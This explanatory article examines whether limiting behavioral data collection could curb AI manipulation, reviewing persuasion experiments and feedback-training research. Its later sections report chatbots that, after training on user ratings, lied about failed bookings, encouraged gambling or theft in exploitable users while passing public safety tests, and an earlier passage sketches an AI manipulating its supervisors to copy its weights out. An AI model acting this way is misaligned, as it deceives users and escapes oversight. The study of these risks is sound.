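# Limits on collecting behavioral data as a safeguard against manipulation by AI

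## What behavioral data is and why limiting it could count as AI safety

Behavioral data is the record of what people do, such as what they click, buy, or type to a friend or a chatbot, where they pause, how they rate a film, and where they carry their phones. It differs from facts people state in a form, such as a date of birth. Companies collect it to run their services, choose advertisements and train artificial intelligence. Privacy laws in many countries limit this collection, chiefly to protect the people the records describe. Some writers on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, think such limits could also make AI systems less able to manipulate people, because the systems would have less information about how people behave.

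### What one evening leaves behind

When someone asks a chatbot about a sore knee and a failing marriage, the chatbot company holds the messages, any photographs, and perhaps signs of how the person reacted to the answers, such as a thumbs-up or an irritated rewording of a question. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as of May 2025. All six appeared to train their language models on customers' chats by default. Most let users opt out, others did not, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The researchers add that a conversation can reveal far more context than a search query or a web form.

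The hour of videos produces different data. A TikTok privacy policy lists the content a user has viewed, the user's searches, "keystroke patterns or rhythms", battery state and audio settings. A new company took over the app's American operations in January 2026 and rewrote the terms. According to Open Terms Archive's *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, the American policy now also covers how long and how often people use the app, their engagement with other users and their interactions with AI. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that these interactions can include prompts, uploads and the AI's responses. Fortune (2026) reported that the company may collect a user's precise location with the user's permission.

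Users mean to tell a video company almost none of what it records about their viewing, but the company can still use those records to guess things about them. For example, if someone lingers on videos about loneliness at one in the morning, the company might guess that they are lonely, even though they never said so.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does through communication. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. They acknowledge that the two are hard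 to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence while also shaming the client's body. They also distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even when the outcome is good, and rational persuasion can also lead to harmful outcomes.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on this distinction, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. People discussed a question of policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one side. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. In one condition the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques; in another they gave it only the goal and an instruction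 not to deceive. The model changed beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success. How often a system tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds are therefore separate quantities, and a limit on data could change one without changing the other.

A system may also manipulate people even if none of its designers intended it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four criteria in the literature for deciding when this has happened and describes problems with each.

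A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a video feed trained to maximize viewing over many weeks has an incentive to shift its users' tastes towards whatever keeps them watching. But a system may never act on such an incentive, and a system without one can still behave manipulatively by accident.

Requiring intent would exclude accidental influence from the definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behavior is consistent with reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective. They make no claim about whether the system has an inner life. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

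Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call the influence persuasion when people are aware of it and assent, and coercion when they are aware but do not assent. It is unclear how much a person must fail to notice for influence to count as covert, since hardly anyone understands how a video feed works. Covert influence does not require lying. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend from flying can mention recent crashes that really happened.

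Identifying harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and people change anyway, often for the better. Making organ donation the default on a form exploits people's inertia and greatly increases registrations. Whether that harms anyone depends on value judgments that can't be settled by measurement.

Carroll and colleagues name limited data among the reasons a system might fail to pursue an incentive it has. They also observe that a system with little power to influence people will probably have little incentive to try. If behavioral data adds to that power, withholding it could weaken both the ability and the incentive. It could also make manipulation less covert, because people cannot guard against an appeal to a weakness they do not know a company has recorded.

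The same knowledge can also be used honestly. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalization, which means adapting a message to the individual. Telling a person with a history of burnout why a holiday would do them good is rational persuasion, and it is better for being personal. They worry that personalization makes manipulation more effective, as when a system tries fearmongering on someone prone to anxiety. A limit on data would restrict both uses.

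### Who has argued for limits, and why

The safety argument is that a system needs a working model of a person to manipulate them, and more data makes a better model. People have talked one another into killing with only the crude models in their heads. A machine with years of a person's messages, searches and purchases would start with much more information. On a forum for AI safety researchers, one proponent concluded that people should favor end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message, and AI models that run on the user's own machine. Both keep a company from reading people's data, so it could not train on that data even if it were tempted to.

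That proponent first cited Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the Facebook data of millions of people. The post said this kind of targeting had shifted preferences on a large scale. A reader objected that experiments on political advertising showed the firm's data to be far too crude to have had such an effect, and the proponent accepted the correction and agreed to remove the line. Another reader remarked that exaggerating its powers had helped the firm win clients. The most famous case of manipulation by data is therefore poor evidence that the method works, so the argument has to rest on experiments.

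Forum commenters also raised two more fundamental objections. First, additional data usually improves a model less and less, so someone who has sent unencrypted messages for fifteen years may already have given away most of what a model could use (though old data also becomes outdated as people change their minds). Second, people are less unusual than they think. A system can match a stranger to a familiar group and use whatever works on that group, so a careful person gains little unless everyone like them is careful too. The author conceded that there was no realistic way to stop AI systems from acquiring better models of humans in general, but still hoped to gain some time and to shield people in critical positions, including AI safety researchers.

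Privacy campaigners want many of the same rules for broader reasons. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, argues for data minimization, the principle that a company may collect and use only the data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. AI Now thinks the general wording of European law has achieved little, because firms can always dispute what is "necessary", including whether the wish to maximize advertising revenue justifies almost limitless collection. It would rather ban specific practices outright, and expects such bans to restrain "some of the most concerning AI systems", such as those that run on data about emotions or monitor workers' bodies.

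In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, AI Now's director, Amba Kak, told a House subcommittee in October 2023 that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation". One of her arguments is that data can't be stolen if it was never collected. She also values data minimization because it applies whether or not the user has clicked "agree", which matters most in places like work, where people are in no position to refuse.

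In a white paper on putting "privacy first," the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls on lawmakers to ban advertising that targets people by their online behavior, forbid any data processing beyond what is strictly necessary to provide what a person asked for, and require opt-in consent as well. EFF presents these rules as a remedy for problems ranging from children's mental health to the decline of newspapers. Its passage on generative AI is about companies that train on their customers' private information, not about advanced AI that manipulates people.

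Few people have explicitly argued for limiting behavioral data collection as an AI safety measure. The detailed legal proposals come from people with another purpose, which in some cases would lead to different rules than a focus on safety would.

### Protecting the person described and protecting everyone else

A privacy law requires a company to have a valid reason to hold a record about someone, and that person's consent is often enough. A safety rule would aim to reduce the power of AI systems over everyone, including people who have never used the service, so users' consent would not be sufficient. If a million volunteers let a developer record which appeals persuade them, the developer can build a system that is better at persuading everyone who resembles them, including people who never consented.

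Advertising already works in a similar way. EFF describes "lookalike audiences," in which an advertiser specifies a set of people and Facebook or Google finds others with similar behavior profiles, so each person who shares their history makes strangers easier to find.

Anonymized data shows the gap most clearly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to information that nobody can trace to a person. But removing names does little for the safety aim, because developers can learn how people react to a countdown timer as well from nameless purchase histories as from named ones. Removing names also does not always conceal the person. In later testimony to a Senate committee, Kak cited research suggesting that systems like ChatGPT can make detailed and sensitive inferences even from prompts that look anonymous.

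Public posts raise a related difficulty. King and colleagues note that the GDPR covers publicly available personal data, while California's privacy law excludes most of it, including social media profiles. People who post publicly may have little expectation of privacy, but every developer that scrapes the web can collect their posts, whereas a private message reaches perhaps one or two companies. Arguments in public forums are also unusually instructive, since they show what people were told and whether they changed their minds. A rule written purely for safety might therefore treat these arguments as a greater concern than private holiday photographs.

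Conversely, some sensitive data is of little use for manipulation. A passport number is among the worst things a company can leak, but a model can learn almost nothing from it about what would change the passport holder's mind.

### Four routes from data to influence

Behavioral data can add to an AI system's influence in four ways.

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The system consults stored information about one identifiable person. | A shopping assistant retrieves a customer's old chats about illness and words an insurance offer to match. |
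| Feedback data | Developers train the system on records that pair what it did with how people reacted. | Users give a thumbs-up to flattering answers, and the next version flatters more. |
| General model of people | The system applies knowledge learned from many people to someone whose data nobody collected. | A fundraising bot tells a first-time visitor that most of the neighbors have already given. |
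| Live signals | The system reads information during the interaction, whether or not anyone stores it. | A voice agent detects hesitation and announces a discount that ends tonight. |

A rule against keeping records directly affects profiles and feedback data. It has less effect on a general model that developers have already trained, or on signals that disappear when the conversation ends. There are also more radical ideas for dealing with the general model, such as keeping psychology research out of training sets or building AI that does not model humans at all.

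How well a limit on data collection prevents manipulation depends largely on who is doing the manipulating. The simplest case is a company that obeys the law, because the limit binds it directly. Such a company may manipulate people without malice, simply by training a feed to hold their attention.

Criminals ignore limits on data collection, but they usually depend on data that someone else stored, so limiting what lawful companies collect leaves less to steal. Kak borrows the phrase "goldmines for cyber criminals" to describe the large collections that result when firms keep everything.

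EFF points out that states can buy data, steal it or compel companies to hand it over. They can also collect their own or inherit existing databases. Kak gives the example of the Taliban, which obtained biometric records of Afghan citizens from American-managed databases. Storing less data helps here too, but no commercial privacy law will stop a government from watching its own population.

The remaining possibility is an AI system that pursues its own goals. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at Britain's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) calls influence over humans "foundational" to other dangers. For example, a system might need a person's help to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the company's control. Legal penalties would not deter such a system the way they deter a firm, and a capable one might buy data through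 shell companies or break into databases. A limit on data can reduce only what the system starts with, which is the data its developers trained it on and the data its operators let it read. Its most useful targets would be the few employees who supervise it, and it may see their instructions and messages in the ordinary course of its work, regardless of the rules on data about the public.

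## Tailoring persuasion to one person from a stored profile

When people worry about manipulation by AI, most picture a system that draws on a profile, a company's stored file on one person. Privacy laws apply directly to these profiles, so the laws' value as a safeguard depends largely on how much a profile adds to the system's persuasiveness. Experimenters can measure this by giving some people a system that has information about them and others the same system without it. The published results look contradictory at first, partly because some experiments left out the group whose system had no personal information.

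### From a file to a message

The process starts with collecting data, such as a survey, a purchase history or old chats. These raw records are long and messy, so the next step is to infer the person's traits from them. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews older research in which Kosinski and colleagues predicted personal traits from Facebook Likes with high accuracy. A language model can now make such inferences and describe them in ordinary sentences. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn questionnaire scores into a short description of each participant. For example, it described the trait psychologists call "need for cognition" as "likes mental challenges."

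The description then goes into the prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. The same model can serve a million people, each with a different description, without retraining. Finally, the model writes its argument, usually with instructions to use the description.

When a user's history is long, a system has to choose which parts to read. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first generates a question about the user. For a post on healthcare policy, the question might be whether the writer puts individual autonomy above collective benefit. The system then searches the writer's old posts for relevant passages and summarizes them into a profile for that occasion.

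Tailoring can help only if people differ in what persuades them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that researchers have disputed how much people differ. In an invented example, a campaign for a tram line has one argument about cost and another about fairness. The cost argument moves homeowners by 10 points and renters by 6, while the fairness argument moves homeowners by 5 and renters by 9. If half the town rents, sending everyone the cost argument yields 8 points on average and sending each person the better argument yields 9.5, so a perfect profile adds 1.5 points. If the profile puts three people in ten in the wrong group, the gain shrinks to 0.3, and with four in ten wrong, the tailored campaign does slightly worse than sending everyone the cost argument. A chatbot can also ask people whether they rent instead of relying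 on a profile.

### Early experiments

In 2017 work cited by Meguellati and colleagues, Matz and colleagues matched appeals to people's psychological traits and saw substantial changes in behavior. ChatGPT later made such messages easy to write. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people, in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to readers' psychological profiles influenced them significantly more than messages it had not matched.

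Political messages gave weaker results. In the same review, Meguellati and colleagues describe experiments by Argyle and colleagues in which AI-written arguments changed attitudes, but tailored ones did only modestly better than a good generic one. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) suggested that tailoring a fixed message to someone's demographics might add little, but tailoring a whole conversation might add more.

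Research on advertising suggests something similar, though less clearly. In their first study, Meguellati and colleagues had 400 people choose between ads that a language model and human experts had each written for particular personality types. People chose the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, about as often as the human experts' ads. In a second study, with 800 people, the ads used appeals meant for everybody, such as authority and scarcity, and people chose the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. The AI's advantage over human writers appeared only in the untailored ads. But the researchers did not compare tailored AI ads with untailored ones, and they recorded which ads people preferred, not what they bought.

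### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested tailoring in conversation. The article covers three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, describes the methods and reports more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

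British adults rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, then talked to a model instructed to move them towards one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people then rated the statements again. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' final ratings, which ran from about 8.6 to 11.8 points for the leading commercial models. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

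The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways. In the first experiment, they added the person's starting score and written reasons for it to the prompt. In the second, they trained models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal information, now expanded by nine items including age, education, party and trust in AI. In the second and third experiments, they also used a reward model, trained to predict how well a response will score. It used the same personal information to select the reply it predicted would work best on that person.

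Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounts for a little under 5% of the effect. Compared with each leading model's effect separately, 0.43 points would be between about 3.6% and 5%. A small study can miss an effect of this size, but this one was large enough to detect it and to show that it was small.

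Records of other people's reactions had a larger effect. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved, and it could also work without any information about the individual. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as that of a far larger GPT-4o. The average gain for commercial models was only about 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a commercial model's drafts may resemble one another, leaving the reward model less to choose from.

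| What the researchers changed | Added persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information, all three methods together | 0.43 |
| Training open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive dialogues | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
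| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |

For an open model, the records of tens of thousands of other conversations increased persuasion about five times as much as information about the person in the current conversation, and for a commercial model about one and a half times as much. A ban on individual profiles would not restrict that larger source of influence.

Telling models to use facts made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that adapt to the listener did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's core values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. The models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with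 78% under the other instructions.

Lawmakers can draw only limited conclusions from the 0.43-point difference, for two reasons. The "untailored" models still read everything people typed during the conversation, so the figure measures how much a profile adds to the persuasive effect of a conversation, not the full effect of knowing about a person. The personal information also came from a survey people had answered minutes earlier, not from behavioral data such as browsing history.

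### What the 81.2% figure compares

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from Salvi and colleagues, who had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 on set topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information." Participants rated their agreement with the topic on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

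Compared with human debaters who had no personal facts, GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of a higher level of agreement by 81.2%. When one opponent was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one in 64.4% of cases. These figures combine the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of providing the facts. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over the same baseline, which was not statistically significant. Having the facts did not detectably help human debaters.

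The comparison most relevant to a limit on data is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported this difference as significant, with a P-value of 0.04, because of a calculation error. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, put the difference at 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P-value of 0.07. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personal information gave GPT-4 an additional advantage. The interval is compatible with no gain, with a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, and with a doubling of the odds.

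Other details of the experiment also make a large effect from personalization less likely. The researchers found that GPT-4 used very similar language whether or not it had facts about its opponent. On topics where people held strong opinions, even its advantage over human debaters was no longer significant. On the other hand, GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at each stage. That is too little to win by piling up evidence, so knowing which argument to pick may help more.

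*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes the baseline for the 81.2% figure correctly in its introduction, but then treats the figure as the rise produced by personalization alone and uses it to decide how many participants to recruit. In the paper's own experiment, with 835 people, personalized texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. The experiment included no unpersonalized GPT-4 texts, so it doesn't show whether using the profiles made the texts more persuasive.

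Meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can't yet settle whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. Only one of the seven, by Salvi and colleagues, used personalization. The literature search ended in May 2025, and the newest model covered is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

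### When the profile is wrong

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured small donations rather than opinions. Each participant read six short posts on behalf of cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some addressed the reader's own group by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and the rest addressed the wrong group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

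In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more in donations than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, readers gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus after a tailored post, 11.1% after a generic one and 11.0% after a wrongly tailored one. Tailoring did increase donations, but only by about a quarter of a cent. Wrong tailoring did not reduce donations this time, although in both experiments readers rated the AI's wrongly tailored posts as less persuasive.

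It is hard to say why tailoring worked in only one experiment, because the AI-written posts were the same in both. The human writers were students trained in behavioral science in the first experiment and ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves in the second. People writing for others like themselves can draw on knowledge that a four-item profile doesn't contain. But Caffier and colleagues found no significant evidence that tailoring helped the human posts more than the AI posts, so chance may explain the result equally well.

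Mistakes in a profile matter more outside the laboratory, where companies guess many traits instead of asking people about them. A rule that left companies with less detailed and less accurate profiles might make some of their tailored messages less persuasive than untailored ones.

### Flattery and trust

A profile could also increase a model's influence indirectly, by leading the model to flatter the person or the person to trust the model more. That influence wouldn't show up in a nine-minute argument.

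In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine language models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They gave the models descriptions of invented users, with details such as age, education and personality. With a description in the prompt, the models generally offered more emotional validation and hedged more. The effect on substance depended on the setting. The models became more likely to challenge the user's framing of a problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's side in debates. In one test, two copies of a model argued for ten rounds, and the defending copy abandoned its position more often when the challenger drew on an invented life story.

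When a model gives way to a user, the user is steering the model, at least in that exchange. But people may come to trust a model that agrees with them and then follow its advice in other exchanges. Kelley and Riedl tested models, not people, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, did test people, and found no such gain in trust. They told 407 British participants about an invented city's planned flood barrier and the budget that experts had recommended for its risks. A GPT-5.4 assistant then argued against the experts. For half the participants, it framed its explanations around their work, studies or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, this framing made it less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. A warm tone without the framing reduced its persuasiveness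 by a similar amount. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as with neither.

Neither the framing nor the warmth detectably changed people's trust or their decisions. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The loss of persuasiveness is uncertain because the tailored answers were also about 21 words longer and easier to read. Once Yazan and colleagues accounted for these differences, the separate effects of framing and warmth were no longer significant. Their assistant also told people it was explaining things "based on your background," which a manipulator would have good reason not to do.

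### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers' choice of comparison groups. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every participant received tailored political answers, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. When the team added a fourth experiment with an untailored group, they found no significant difference. Without such a group, researchers can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of talking to a chatbot. The lack of an untailored group can't explain all of the positive results, since Matz and colleagues and the second donation experiment included generic messages and still found a gain.

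The kind of information may matter too. Teeny and Matz, whom Yazan and colleagues cite, argue that tailoring to a trait should do little for people who don't attach much weight to that trait. Many 45-year-olds, for example, give their age little thought. Personality or moral values might be more useful to a persuader, and the more successful experiments of Matz and colleagues used psychological profiles. *The levers of political persuasion* complicates this explanation, because its models received people's own reasons for their views, which seem about as relevant as personal information can be, and the gain was still under a point.

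Politics may be a poor place to look for large gains from tailoring. Researchers assign the issue and the side, so the model can adapt only the argument. A company with a profile can also choose whom to approach, what to offer them and when. For example, a shop that knows a customer has just had a baby can sell them diapers without being especially persuasive. None of these experiments measured that advantage, and they mostly looked only at opinions, ratings and very small sums of money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that AI can also influence what people do, but it doesn't show how much a profile would contribute. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which concerns AI that adapts to signals from the body, also notes large studies in which microtargeting added little to a strong generic prompt.

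### Longer histories

None of these experiments gave a persuader months or years of someone's clicks, purchases and messages and then measured how far it could move that person towards a chosen goal. Two of the 2026 papers come closest, each in a different way.

Park and colleagues used people's real histories to predict persuasion, but did not try to persuade anyone themselves. They used data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to any comment that changes their mind. For each post, they collected an average of 784 items its author had previously written on Reddit. The task was to predict which comments had earned the mark. With a profile from their system, Llama 3.3 70B improved its F1 score from 33% to 47%. F1 measures how well a model finds the successful comments while avoiding false alarms.

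The gain was smaller on a second measure, the probability that a model ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one, where guessing would score 50%. The profile raised this from about 65% to 68%, though for GPT-4o mini it fell slightly, from 64% to 63%. Profiles from older, general-purpose methods often did worse than no profile at all, and Park and colleagues found that the useful facts about a person changed from one post to the next. Hundreds of old posts did contain some information about what would change a person's mind, but it was hard to extract, and models could achieve most of their accuracy from the post and the comment alone. Purchases or private messages might reveal more or less than old posts do.

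In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a description drawn from a questionnaire that typically took 26 minutes to fill in, and a third's received nothing. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model and found it more useful as the days went by. After the first session, people with a personalized model were less inclined to take its advice than people in the third group. The first group's model had no summaries yet, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off. By the fifth day the gap had narrowed considerably.

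The model in this experiment gave advice and had no hidden goal, and people talked to it for only five days. Two of the exploratory results would matter if they held up over a longer period. In a final task, people who had talked to the model with a memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions than the untailored group did, but no more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal information also rose faster from day to day. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct these two results for the number of comparisons they made, so either could be due to chance. If the second is real, people tell more to a system that remembers what they said, which gives it more to add to their stored profile.

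## Training AI on people's recorded reactions

Feedback data can change an AI system and so affect everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas a profile helps the system choose words for one person. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately used records of people's reactions to make chatbots more persuasive. A company that only wants satisfied customers can also end up with a manipulative system, because misleading people is sometimes the easiest way to please them.

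### How reactions change a model

A chatbot answers a question, and the user taps a thumbs-up, rewords the question angrily or comes back the next day. The company logs the answer with the reaction. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat behavior that earns a high numerical score, called the reward. Here the reward is based on the reactions, so the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that drew good reactions and less likely to give answers like those that drew bad ones. The company releases the new version, and the process repeats with people's reactions to it.

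In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[R(x, y)]

A policy is a rule for choosing an answer y to a user's message x. R(x, y) is the user's reaction expressed as a number, and E is the average over users, messages and answers. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or whether the user is better off a month later, so these affect training only if they affect the reaction.

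Suppose a hundred people ask a chatbot whether they should keep gambling to win back their losses. Ninety-eight of them would give a thumbs-up to honest advice 80% of the time and to encouragement to keep gambling 30% of the time. The other two badly want encouragement, and would give a thumbs-up to it 90% of the time and to honest advice 20% of the time.

| Policy | Score with the 98 | Score with the 2 | Average score |
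|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.788 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.312 |
| Encourages only the 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

A chatbot that misleads two people in a hundred scores 0.014 higher than one that is honest with everyone. The margin is small, but nothing in the objective penalizes the deception, and a developer who samples a few ordinary conversations will see a chatbot that gives good advice.

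This policy depends on telling the two groups apart. Let q be the probability, given all the information available to the chatbot, that a user belongs to the group with which encouragement scores higher than honesty. Encouragement then scores 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, and honesty scores 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q). Encouragement scores higher once q exceeds 5/12, or about 42%. If the chatbot has only the overall rate of 2% to go on, it scores best by being honest with everyone. If a phrase in someone's message raises q to 50%, it scores better by encouraging that person.

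### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this cycle with language models playing the users. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, and a simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model on the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only separate examples of good and bad answers, the kind of data companies get free from their users.

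| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A user wants approval for gambling, drug use, theft or violence. | It encouraged the behavior and sometimes explained how to go about it. |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see that. | It said the booking had gone through, carried on as if nothing had happened, or talked the user out of booking. |
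| Advice on an action | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. | It left out the drawbacks, and simulated users took the harmful action much more often. |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's politics. | It agreed strongly, even with extreme views. |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit proposed taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory.

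This surprised the researchers, because the original model almost never behaved this way and new strategies could arise in training only through random variation among answers. Small variations seem to have been enough, since an answer slightly more approving than the rest got a slightly better rating, and the next round started from there. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behavior increase in the same way in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

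In the booking case, any user might reward the lie, not just a gullible one, because users can't see that the booking failed. But in the therapy-style setting, many real people would prefer a hard truth, so the researchers ran it again with a mixed population of users.

### How the model recognized its targets

In the mixed population, most simulated users rewarded good advice, and a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep. The notes described minority users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at the smallest proportions the researchers tried.

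Those notes are a stored profile, but removing them did not reliably prevent the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues tested this in further experiments, with the population split evenly between the two kinds of user. When the message itself made the user's attitude fairly clear, the chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than before. When the messages revealed little, it had trouble after one message but none after two. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, it could rely only on how the conversation developed, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

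In another version, the two groups' notes differed only in the user's favorite color. People who liked red rewarded harmful encouragement, and people who liked blue did not. The chatbot learned this pattern faster than it had with descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it careful with people described as gullible. Any trait that correlates with exploitable reactions can serve as the cue, including traits like favorite color that a ban on recording sensitive traits would not cover.

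### Why tests missed it and filters sometimes made it subtler

The researchers gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users. When 2% of the users were exploitable, the trained models scored no differently from the original model. The tests consist of quiz questions, requests for comments on a poem or a proof, and half-finished sentences, and they include no users like those the chatbot had learned to mislead.

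Another language model could recognize the more blatant behavior when it read conversations like those used in training. Only the developer has those conversations, so an outside tester would probably miss the problem.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The other was to use GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before training, which helped in several settings. In the booking setting, it mostly stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting successful bookings, but the chatbot began to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

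If a filter fails to recognize some of the highest-rated conversations as harmful, they stay in the training data, and training makes conversations like them more common. The researchers had even told the filtering model that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deception. In the therapy-style and political settings, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

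### What simulated users cannot show

The experiments show that this training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so among real people. The researchers chose how the exploitable users would react. They also made the booking tool fail every time, and in the advice setting they arranged for users who took the harmful action to have a good experience, which they concede is unrealistic. In most settings the simulated user was the same Llama model the chatbot started from, so the chatbot may partly have learned which replies get good reactions from Llama.

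Real ratings are also sparser than the simulation's, which covered every reply. A company gets ratings only from users who choose to press a button, and nobody knows whether the most exploitable people do so more or less often than others. Some users complain later, after discovering that their hotel reservation doesn't exist.

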